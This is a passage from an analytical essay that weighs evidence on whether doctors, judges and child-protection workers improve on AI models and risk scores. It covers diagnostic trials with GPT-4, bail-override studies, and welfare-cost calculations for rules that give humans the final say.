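An early trial of how doctors use such models, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024), had discouraging results. In late 2023, 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases adapted from real patients. All could use their normal references, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4, then a leading model. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had written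 them.

The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 themselves, its median score was 92%, and they estimated that it scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

Of the 19 points available for each case, 15 went to the list of possible diagnoses and the evidence about them, and only 4 to the final diagnosis and next steps, so these scores are not rates of correct diagnosis. A doctor who found the right answer but wrote little about the alternatives would lose points, so part of the gap may reflect how thoroughly GPT-4 writes. The researchers had also refined their instructions to GPT-4 beforehand, while the doctors had to improvise theirs. Poor instructions might explain the result, or doctors might have dismissed correct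 suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested neither explanation.

### Whether a better workflow closes the gap

A later trial used the same cases and scoring but changed how doctors and the model worked together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues set up a version of GPT-4 that analyzed each case, compared its analysis with the doctor's, and criticized every diagnosis that either proposed. Some of the 70 doctors saw the model's analysis before giving their own, and others afterwards.

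| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% (median about 90%) |

The assisted doctors kept 7 to 10 points of the AI's 12-point lead. The remaining gap was not statistically significant, but the AI's average comes from only 30 responses, so the trial could have missed a real loss of a few points.

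Everett and colleagues credit the new workflow for the improvement over the first trial. Experience with generative AI may also have contributed, since 39% of their doctors used it at least weekly, compared with 16% in the first trial.

Even without a special workflow, doctors using a chatbot can also score about as well as the chatbot alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 92 doctors decided what to do next for patients in five written cases, such as one with a lump in the lung found by accident. Doctors with ordinary ChatGPT and brief instructions scored 43.0%, doctors without it scored 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. The assisted doctors therefore kept nearly all of the model's advantage over unassisted doctors, although the margin of error allows for a score up to 9 points below the model's.

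The scoring helps explain why. Graders gave credit for every reasonable point and took nothing off for wrong ones, so a doctor could add ideas to the chatbot's list without losing points. In a real clinic, a doctor who adds a bad idea may order a harmful test. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* cautions that results from the diagnosis and management trials may differ because of their tasks or scoring, so they don't show that doctors handle AI better when choosing treatments.

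In the teammate trial, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first. Answering first should preserve the doctor's independent judgment, but it made the model's answer less independent. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the model had been given them, and 3% of the time when it had not. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore withhold the doctor's answer from the model until the model has given its own.

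Pooled studies also suggest that AI helps doctors more reliably than doctors help AI. In 2025 Liu and colleagues combined 52 studies of clinicians working with medical AI. They found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) quotes the finding that teams "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor surpassed the better of the two.

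Assisted doctors who don't outperform the AI may still match it, in which case a rule requiring them adds time and expense without reducing accuracy. The pooled evidence on language models is still thin. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies, only two of which could be pooled to estimate how much the models improved accuracy. The estimate was so imprecise that it was compatible with anything from great harm to great benefit.

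### Wrong advice

Doctors often review an AI's advice to catch its mistakes, and several experiments have tested whether they do. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes one with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made their decisions less accurate than those made without AI. Training may not solve this. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues in which wrong recommendations lowered doctors' accuracy by 14 to 18 points, even though the doctors had 20 hours of training in using AI.

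*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, September 2026) reports an experiment in which 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions in only some of them, chosen at random. When its leading suggestions were wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched one of them in 56% of the consultations where the doctor could see them and 39% of those where the doctor could not. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, seeing the AI's mistakes led doctors to repeat some of them, but more than a third of the time they would have made the same mistake anyway.

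Overall, the AI still helped. The doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one 75% of the time with the AI and 62% without it. That comparison probably overstates the AI's benefit, because the unassisted doctors could not look anything up. One of the researchers also works for the company that makes the AI.

Whether an AI's advice helps doctors on balance depends on how often it is wrong. If correct advice raises a doctor's accuracy by 5 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 20, seeing the advice helps only when the AI errs in fewer than 20% of cases. An experiment that plants many errors shows how well doctors detect them, but it can greatly exaggerate the harm the same AI would do in practice. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), which did not focus on errors, doctors who started with a wrong diagnosis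 corrected it 35% to 47% of the time after seeing the AI's answer. Doctors also sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis, but every doctor improved overall.

Mistakes that doctors copy from the AI don't count toward the override loss, but they weaken the case for human authority. A doctor who accepts the AI's mistakes and rejects some of its correct answers gives patients less protection than the rule is meant to provide.

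### The argument for AI without doctors

In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published an essay arguing that AI alone will soon provide better care than doctors, with or without AI. Its authors were the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the researcher Abe Baker-Butler, and Neal and Vinod Khosla. The opening, on Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, sets out three premises:

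1. Language models already rival or outperform doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it may lose skills.
3. Where AI alone consistently outperforms doctors alone, it also outperforms doctors who use AI.

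The paper concludes that having doctors correct the AI is "likely to worsen rather than improve" its performance. It predicts that autonomous AI will be ready for some medical work, perhaps much of it, by 2030, though regulators have not yet decided how to license it.

The evidence for the first premise is impressive but uneven. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of 302 of those cases. On 56 other difficult cases, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as doctors and spent 19% less on tests. But the doctors in that comparison worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which doctors normally have. A trial with actual patients is more persuasive, although it covers a narrow task. People with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin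 reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary care.

Most of the other evidence comes from simulated patients or written cases, as the authors acknowledge. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they make an exception for radiology, where they think doctors and AI work best together because AI alone has not reliably outperformed doctors. That exception may be too generous to radiologists, since software found more cancers than the first human reader in the British screening study.

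For the third premise, the authors cite the 2024 review of 106 experiments, in which people assisted by an AI that was better than they were did worse on average than the AI alone. They also cite GPT-4's score of 92%, compared with 76% for doctors who used it. A gap that large isn't inevitable, since doctors in the teammate trial used the same cases and came much closer to the AI. When a doctor and an AI are evenly matched, the doctor can improve on what the AI produces alone. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 health professionals rated explanations of end-of-life care. They preferred AI drafts that doctors had revised to texts by either doctors or AI alone. The main analysis found no clear difference between the doctors' texts and the AI's.

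Emanuel's better argument for the third premise depends more on arithmetic than on how doctors behave. He told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it can introduce errors of their own. With only one mistake to correct in every 1,000 cases, even a very careful doctor would struggle to help. The argument is weaker for an AI like o3, whose first choice was wrong in 40% of the complex cases.

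Two of the authors stand to gain from autonomous AI, so it is worth checking how they selected their evidence. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which provides primary care online, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. epocrates reports that they dismissed a review of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, on the grounds that 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But their own figure of 92% also comes from an old model.

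This choice is partly defensible. If an old model outperformed doctors, newer ones probably do too, whereas a tie with an old model is little evidence about newer ones. That reasoning supports the first premise but not the third, because doctors may also learn to use AI better, and a gap measured when few of them had much experience with chatbots may not last.

### The doctors' replies

Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association (AMA), asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. That depends on what patients want today, which could change. His stronger objection is that performing a diagnostic test does not amount to practicing medicine. In a framework published that week, the AMA says doctors must balance competing risks and make decisions that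 reflect each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. On this view, an AI could diagnose better than a doctor and still be unfit to decide whether a frail patient should have surgery.

The management trial tested some of this work. On questions that depended on the details of the case, doctors with GPT-4 scored 42%, compared with 35% for those without it, so AI can help with a patient's circumstances as well as with medical facts. But the written cases already included the relevant circumstances, which in a clinic someone has to learn from the patient. The AMA's argument also does not show that a doctor should be able to overrule an AI's diagnosis, because a doctor could accept it and then help the patient choose a treatment.

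In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects to how researchers measure good care. Hospitals have spent decades tracking processes, such as whether doctors follow guidelines, and have learned that better processes don't always make patients healthier. Most of the evidence for AI also concerns processes. Ranji points to a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI assistant improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect how often treatment failed.

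The Kenyan trial tested AI as an assistant, so it can't show how AI would perform alone. It does show that a measured improvement may not benefit patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies, most of which reported benefits from combining people and AI, but the studies usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. Higher scores therefore don't establish that patients get better care, whether from AI alone or from doctors assisted by it.

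The cardiologist Eric Topol made the related point that AI's superiority "remains unproven" because the studies did not involve real medical practice. Emanuel agrees that AI needs real-world trials but blames the shortage on regulatory, liability and payment rules, which assume that a doctor is in charge. If he is right, defenders of those rules cannot use the shortage as evidence against AI, though it is still unknown whether AI would pass such trials.

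Not all doctors rejected the essay. Vinay Prasad called its central claim "absolutely possible", while noting that he had rarely seen doctors so angry.

### Pooling diagnoses without a final say

The most encouraging results for human involvement come from combining doctors' and models' answers by a fixed formula, so that neither has the final say. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) did this with five language models and 2,133 written cases that doctors had already diagnosed on an online platform. Groups that mixed doctors and models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models. Adding even one doctor improved every model, although most of the models were better than the average doctor.

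The doctors helped because they made different mistakes from the models. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list of five, an individual doctor included it 30% to 38% of the time. Models were more likely to share a wrong answer with one another than with a doctor.

The formula gave a diagnosis one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third for third, and so on. It then multiplied the points by a weight for how accurate that source had been on other cases. Suppose a breathless patient has heart failure. A doctor lists asthma first, one model lists pneumonia first and another lists a blood clot in the lung first, but all three list heart failure second. If their weights are equal, heart failure gets one and a half points in total and each of the others gets one. The combined list puts the correct diagnosis first, even though none of the three lists did, because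 each had a different wrong diagnosis in first place and all had heart failure in second.

Voting can also improve yes-or-no decisions, even though everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer. If three diagnosticians are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. In practice, people tend to find the same cases hard, so voting helps less. In the cancer-diagnosis experiment in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people without AI were right 68% of the time on average. Majority votes were right about 71% of the time, compared with about 76% if errors had been independent.

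Unlike a voter, a doctor with the final say has to choose which answer to believe. Amoei and colleagues give a hypothetical example that shows how hard this is. In 1,000 cases, only the doctor is wrong in 80, only the model is wrong in 60, and both are wrong in 15. The doctor alone is therefore right in 905 cases and the model alone in 925. Because exactly one of them is right in 140 cases, someone who could always tell which one would reach 985, but someone who tossed a coin would reach only 915, fewer than the model alone. To improve on the model, the doctor has to settle more than 80 of those 140 disagreements (57%) correctly.

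Pooling also requires the doctor and the model to answer separately, since each can influence the other. Amoei and colleagues therefore recommend that doctors record their own judgment before seeing the model's, and that disagreements be settled by a second doctor who has seen neither answer.

Zöller and colleagues did not test whether showing the group's answer to the doctor responsible for a decision would improve that decision. They used written cases chosen partly for teaching, and models from 2024 or earlier. Adding doctors also helped the best model least, so the benefit may shrink as models improve.

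If the benefit carries over to clinics, it is a reason to keep doctors involved in diagnosis, but also a reason not to let each doctor make the final decision alone. A law that requires a doctor to make the final diagnosis lets the doctor consult the group but does not let the group's vote decide the diagnosis. Such a law could therefore reduce accuracy even where assisted doctors are as accurate as the AI alone.

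## Judges, child-protection workers and risk scores

A bail judge, like a doctor making a diagnosis, makes a prediction, but the judge's decision determines whether anyone will learn if it was right. After an arrest in the United States, the judge decides whether the defendant goes home or stays in jail until the case ends. The judge can release the defendant outright, attach conditions such as regular check-ins, or set money bail, a sum the defendant must put up to leave. Judges are meant to release most people, and the usual reasons for detaining someone are that they may miss a court date or commit another crime. Many courts therefore give judges a risk score computed mainly from the defendant's age and criminal record.

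### Whose outcomes are missing

Selective labels are a problem here too, because defendants in jail cannot skip court or rob a shop. The missing outcomes affect the algorithm's record more than the judge's. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see a risk score and a recommendation. Their figures imply roughly this division of every 100 defendants:

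| | Judge released | Judge detained |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommended release | 74 (outcome seen) | 10 (outcome never seen) |
| Algorithm recommended detention | 9 (outcome seen) | 7 (outcome never seen) |

Court records contain the outcomes of all 83 people the judges released, so the judges can be scored. The algorithm would have released 84 people, but the judges detained ten of them, so some of the outcomes needed to score it are missing. Assuming that those ten would have behaved like the other 74 would be wrong if the judges had good reasons for detaining them. Angelova and colleagues calculate that, under the best and worst possible assumptions about detained defendants, anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges could be doing worse than the algorithm.

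Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, addressed the problem partly through the near-random assignment of cases to judges. If a strict judge and a lenient one receive similar defendants, the behavior of those whom only the lenient judge releases gives some indication of how the strict judge's detainees would have behaved if released.

In one simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, letting an algorithm rank defendants by risk and choose whom to detain lowered crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or lowered the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could also reduce racial disparities while achieving these gains. These are upper estimates from a simulation, but they strongly support premise 1, that algorithms outperform people on some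 decisions. They don't show how well judges would decide with the algorithm's help.

### Judges who overrule a score

Angelova and colleagues tested that arrangement on 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard between 2016 and 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as age at first arrest and number of pending charges, then sorts defendants into six levels of risk. It recommends detention only for defendants at the highest risk level for new crime. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released more than half of those it recommended detaining.

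A judge might override the algorithm because its cutoff seems too strict or too lenient, or because the judge disagrees about which defendants are riskier. Only the second reason concerns accuracy. Angelova and colleagues isolated it by comparing each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

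The researchers needed the average misconduct rate of everyone below a given score, including people whom judges had detained. Judges in the city worked rotating shifts, so which judge a defendant got was close to random within any one kind of shift. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so the misconduct rate among their defendants was close to the rate for the whole group. For each cutoff, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's defendants against the judge's release rate, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave estimated misconduct rates of 13.8% for defendants whom the algorithm would have released and 14.7% for all defendants.

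If the algorithm had released defendants at the same rates as the judges, misconduct would have been 2.4 percentage points lower, a difference equal to 15% of the average rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues kept the 90% figure in the version they published in 2025. A more sophisticated algorithm, built by machine learning from the same facts, would have lowered misconduct by another 0.4 percentage points and outperformed 95% of the judges.

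An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. This is the least certain of the results, with a margin of error from about 42% to 97%. Among defendants whom the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% for all defendants. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of those they jailed would have committed misconduct. If the estimate for all defendants were one percentage point higher, which is well within its margin of error, that share would be about 15%, and the judges as a group would appear only slightly worse than random release.

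The comparison with the algorithm is more robust. For the lower risk scores, at least one judge usually released everyone, so the researchers had little to extrapolate. When they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and made extreme assumptions about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

### What the better judges did differently

Some of the differences among judges persisted. A judge's performance in the first half of the period predicted performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise. Angelova and colleagues therefore divided the judges into a low-skill group, in which each judge had at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, and a high-skill group of everyone else.

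The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar records. Years of experience, political party and having a law degree made no significant difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

High-skill and low-skill judges used private information differently. Judges in this city usually decided before the hearing, from a written report, so the researchers could see much of what the judges had seen. Low-skill judges were harsher than high-skill judges toward people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although these facts predict little. They were more lenient when an officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to other people, even though such factors predict more.

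Low-skill judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. High-skill judges' release rates did not change. In a survey that 28 judges answered, the high-skill judges reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, addiction and financial resources.

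Some of the better judges' advantage may have come from changing defendants' behavior rather than predicting it. These judges were 13 points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to set conditions about drugs and alcohol, and treatment may have prevented some misconduct. A court that followed the algorithm on whom to release could order the same treatment.

The average loss is an argument for making the algorithm's decision binding, whereas the lasting differences in skill are an argument for letting the best judges override it. The second rule would gain little over the first. Misconduct was 1.5 points lower than under the algorithm for the high-skill group and 3.5 points higher for the low-skill group. For these figures to average 2.4, the high-skill group must have handled about 22% of the cases, which gives the following comparison:

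| Who may override the algorithm | Misconduct compared with the algorithm alone |
|---|---|
| Every judge | 2.4 points higher |
| No judge | the same |
| Only high-skill judges | about 0.3 points lower |

Ending overrides altogether would therefore achieve most of the possible improvement. The last row is also optimistic, because some judges in the high-skill group were probably lucky. Angelova and colleagues caution that their estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably, so a court would need to track each judge for years before granting anyone a right to override. A defendant's chances already depend on which judge is on duty, so granting that right to only some judges would not introduce this problem. Release rates in this city ranged from just above 70% for the strictest judge to over 95% for the most lenient.

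### Mercy and blame

A judge who ignores a risk score may be pursuing a different aim. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied Virginia courts that used risk scores at sentencing. The scores influenced sentences but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who have high scores but whom courts have long considered less culpable. In a simulation, strictly following the algorithm's recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences.

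In the 2019 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges are also reluctant to jail teenagers and young adults at the bail stage. If so, studies such as the one by Kleinberg and colleagues would overstate how badly judges predict, because some of the apparent mistakes would be deliberate leniency.

Angelova and colleagues reply that under bail law in their city, judges may consider a fact about the defendant only if it bears on the risk of misconduct. The court tells judges this explicitly. Sentencing judges, by contrast, may also weigh punishment and culpability. But bail judges might break this rule, so the reply shows that they fell short of their legal task, not that they predicted badly.

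Other checks test the judges' predictions more directly. If judges looked inaccurate only because they were lenient with young defendants, they should look accurate when the analysis compares defendants of similar age. But the results by age were very similar to the main results, as were those by race, education and severity of the charge. In every subgroup, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Giving more weight to more harmful crimes also changed little, with 91% of judges doing worse. Concern for racial fairness does not explain the losses either, since the more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial disparities.

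These checks make mercy toward any group recorded in the data an unlikely explanation. They cannot rule out mercy for reasons the data don't contain, such as a sick parent at home. A judge who released people for such reasons would look unskilled, and whether anyone was worse off would depend on the value of the care the parent received.

Judges may also want to avoid blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used a change in Kentucky law to separate this motive from the desire for information. Until June 2011, judges could learn whether a defendant's computed risk was low, moderate or high, but received no recommendation. A new law then recommended against money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation stayed the same, so the recommendation gave no new information to a judge who already knew the risk level.

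The recommendation still increased decisions without money bail by 30% to 40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Albright's estimate accounts for some judges having ignored the risk levels until the law required them to consider them. She attributes the increase to the protection from blame that a recommendation gives judges. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the legislature advised release. Without that protection, judges risk more by being lenient than by detaining too many people, because nobody can prove that a jailed defendant would have behaved well, a problem that also hampers researchers.

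However, fear of blame can explain the 2.4-point loss only if it leads judges to detain the wrong defendants, for example those whose crimes would attract the most publicity instead of those most likely to commit a crime. Equal caution toward everyone would not produce the loss, because it would lower the release rate, which Angelova and colleagues hold constant.

### A trial in which the score looked worse

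A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict the evidence against judges. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzes interim data on 1,891 cases in which a judge chose between cash bail and release on a signed promise to return. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history, together with its recommendation.

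The random assignment makes it possible to compare assisted and unassisted judges despite the missing outcomes. Both halves should contain about the same share of people who would commit no new crime if released. If assisted judges release more of those people, they must be setting needless bail for fewer of them. The judges who saw the score agreed with its recommendation about 6 percentage points more often, but they did not make significantly fewer errors of either kind.

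The score never decided a case alone in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results it could have produced, depending on the outcomes that nobody observed. They found that it would have imposed bail on substantially more people who would not have been arrested again. Llama 3, an older language model, had the same fault when given the same facts.

The evidence on total errors is weaker. The score alone had a clearly higher error rate than the judge only among non-white arrestees. Across all arrestees, the judge was clearly better only if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested again. Below that ratio, the data do not show which was better.

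Much of the apparent conflict with the mid-Atlantic study may come from where each study set the cutoff for release. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the score's actual recommendations, which were usually harsher than the judge's decision when the two disagreed. Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm release as many people as each judge did. A hypothetical example shows how a score can do worse than judges in the first comparison and better in the second. Suppose that 25 of 100 arrestees would commit a new crime if released.

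| Who decides | Bail imposed | Needless bail | Released and arrested again | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 12 | 17 | 29 |
| Score with a strict cutoff | 40 | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Score with the judge's release rate | 20 | 11 | 16 | 27 |

The score ranks people slightly better than the judge does, but its strict cutoff more than cancels that advantage. In the mid-Atlantic city the cutoff made little difference, because following the algorithm's recommendations would have meant releasing about 84% of defendants, and the judges released 83%.

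The cutoff may not explain all of the difference between the two studies' results, because they also used different scores and different measures of misconduct, and the Wisconsin sample was about a twentieth the size of the other. But if Dane County had simply put the existing recommendations into effect, more people would have faced needless bail, a problem that a comparison at equal release rates leaves out. To benefit from a better ranking, a county also has to choose a sensible cutoff.

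### When the score itself is broken

Child-protection hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a computed risk score when they decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect an investigator should follow up. For a time, a software fault made the system show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

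Hotline workers had a good chance of noticing the fault because it did not affect the other information they had about the family. Their overrides protected against malfunction, a benefit that can't be measured in a study where the software runs properly throughout. The size of that benefit depends on how often the software fails. Suppose overrides lower accuracy by 2 points when the score is sound and raise it by 10 points when it is corrupted. Overrides then help on balance only if the score is corrupted more than a sixth of the time. If faults are rarer, an agency would do better to check the software automatically and let workers overrule the score when something looks wrong with the data.

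Risk scores can also help child-protection workers who still make the final decision. *Better Together?* (2025), by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, describes a field experiment in which workers could see a score for a randomly chosen share of reports. Children in those reports were less likely to later go to the hospital with injuries. The experiment measured the effect of augmentation by harm to children instead of by agreement with experts, but like the MASAI trial of mammography, it had no group in which the algorithm decided alone.

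## Turning accuracy gaps into welfare costs

Premise 3 of the argument is that overruling better algorithms leaves people significantly worse off. An accuracy gap alone doesn't establish this, because a wrong diagnosis can shorten a patient's life by years or do no harm. To measure a rule's harm, we have to count the errors of each kind that it causes and judge how bad each kind is.

### The welfare formula

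For a rule that gives a person the final say,

yearly cost = number of cases × (expected loss per case under the human final say − expected loss per case under the best arrangement the rule forbids)

where

expected loss = chance of a miss × cost of a miss + chance of a false alarm × cost of a false alarm + cost of people's time

In bail, releasing someone who then commits a crime is a miss, and jailing someone who would have behaved well is a false alarm.

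Two systems can be equally accurate and have very different losses. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease, a miss costs $10,000 and a false alarm costs $500. Leaving out people's time, three systems compare like this:

| System | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious software | 10 | 40 | 95% | $120,000 |
| Relaxed software | 40 | 10 | 95% | $405,000 |
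| Calling everyone healthy | 50 | 0 | 95% | $500,000 |

A fourth system with 5 misses and 55 false alarms would be only 94% accurate but would lose just $77,500.

The cost of a miss depends partly on the dollar value assigned to a life. Economists usually derive that value from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American regulators use somewhat higher values. At $10 million a life, deaths add $10,000 to the average cost of a missed diagnosis if one miss in 1,000 is fatal, but only $100 if one in 100,000 is.

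### What a missed finding on an X-ray costs

Agarwal and colleagues applied a formula of this kind to their experiment with radiologists. For each level of the AI's prediction, they estimated the loss if the AI decided alone, if a radiologist decided alone, and if a radiologist decided after seeing the prediction, then chose the option with the smallest loss. They measured errors in units of one missed diagnosis and did not fix a dollar value for a miss.

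The radiologists' own recommendations were used to weigh false alarms against misses. At the median, they treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss. A quarter of the estimates of this ratio were below 0.27 and a quarter were above 1.26, so some radiologists acted as if a false alarm were worse than a miss.

For cloudy areas in the lungs, unassisted radiologists made errors worth about 12.4 misses per 100 cases. A reading cost $10, roughly what the researchers paid. The total for 100 cases is therefore:

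| | If a miss costs $100 | If a miss costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | $1,240 | $124,000 |
| Radiologists' time | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $2,240 | $125,000 |

Time is almost half of the total in the first column and less than 1% in the second, which changes who should read the X-rays. A $10 reading is worth buying only if it prevents more than $10 of expected loss. If a miss costs $100, radiologists would have to prevent errors equivalent to one miss in every ten cases, and they rarely improve on the AI by that much. If a miss costs $10,000, they would only have to prevent the equivalent of one miss in every thousand cases.

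Agarwal and colleagues find that the AI should decide nearly all cases if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction, and the AI should decide the other 49% alone. Leaving those cases to the AI saves an average of $4.90 per case in radiologists' time and reduces errors compared with having radiologists read everything.

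A rule that requires a radiologist for every image forbids that mixture. For a hospital system with a million such X-rays a year, the rule would waste $4.9 million of radiologists' time. The additional errors could cost far more. If the mixture avoids the equivalent of one miss per 100 cases, and a miss costs $10,000, the errors add $100 million to the yearly cost of the rule.

Better training for radiologists would change the best mixture but wouldn't make it optimal for them to read every case. Even if they combined the AI's prediction with their own reading perfectly, a hospital should send 21% of cases to the AI alone when a miss costs $10,000, because the radiologist would agree with the AI in those cases.

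The estimated time savings are probably too high. The analysis treats the AI as free and considers one finding at a time, but the $10 pays a radiologist to read the whole image. If the radiologist still has to check for a collapsed lung, letting the AI decide about cloudy areas saves little time. Putting a dollar value on the errors also assumes that the expert panel was right and that the patient would have been better off if the radiologist had agreed with it.

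The cost of an error also depends on who is calculating it. A hospital includes the damages it might pay after a missed diagnosis. A legislature should count the patient's injury but not add the damages, since they largely transfer money from the hospital to the patient.

### What overrides cost in a bail court

In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges who could overrule a risk score raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. Multiplying that figure by the number of all defendants would overstate the added misconduct, because it is a share of released defendants only.

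The study covers 37,855 cases over 41 months, or about 11,100 a year. Judges released 83% of the defendants, about 9,200 a year, and 2.4% of 9,200 is about 220 people a year. Applying the 2.4% to all 11,100 would give 266, a fifth too many. The study also reports a 15% increase, but that is relative to the average misconduct rate of 15.9%. Mistaking it for 15 percentage points would give about 1,400 people.

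Angelova and colleagues estimate that automated decisions would prevent about 300 offenses a year, saving $2.8 million. Their count is higher than 220, possibly because one person can commit several offenses. Their figures imply a cost of about $9,300 per offense, so 220 offenses would cost about $2.1 million.

The researchers deliberately set that price low. Within each category of crime, they used the cost of the cheapest offense for which they had an estimate, so they priced a murder as an assault. At $10 million, one murder would cost as much as nearly five years of the estimated loss. The loss would therefore disappear if the judges' overrides prevented one more murder every five years than following the algorithm would have, and it would double if they prevented one fewer. The judges did worse than the algorithm on violent crime overall, which makes it less likely that their overrides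 prevented more murders, but murders are too rare in one city to settle the question.

A court could instead use a better ranking of defendants to jail fewer people. Angelova and colleagues calculate that releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year and yield $58 million in earnings and government benefits, or about $30,000 per person. The misconduct rate would fall from 15.9% to 14.7%, but because more people would be released, the number who commit misconduct would rise from about 1,460 a year to about 1,630.

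Most of the $58 million also shouldn't be counted as a cost of human discretion, because a court could get it without an algorithm by releasing everyone. A fairer comparison holds the number of people who commit misconduct at 1,460 and estimates how many defendants the algorithm could release. Interpolating between the study's misconduct rates for the defendants the algorithm recommends releasing (13.8%) and for all defendants (14.7%) gives a release rate of about 92%. About 1,000 fewer people would go to jail each year, which is worth about $30 million at the study's price. If both misconduct estimates are a percentage point too low, which is within their margin of error, the reduction falls to about 550 people, worth about $16 million.

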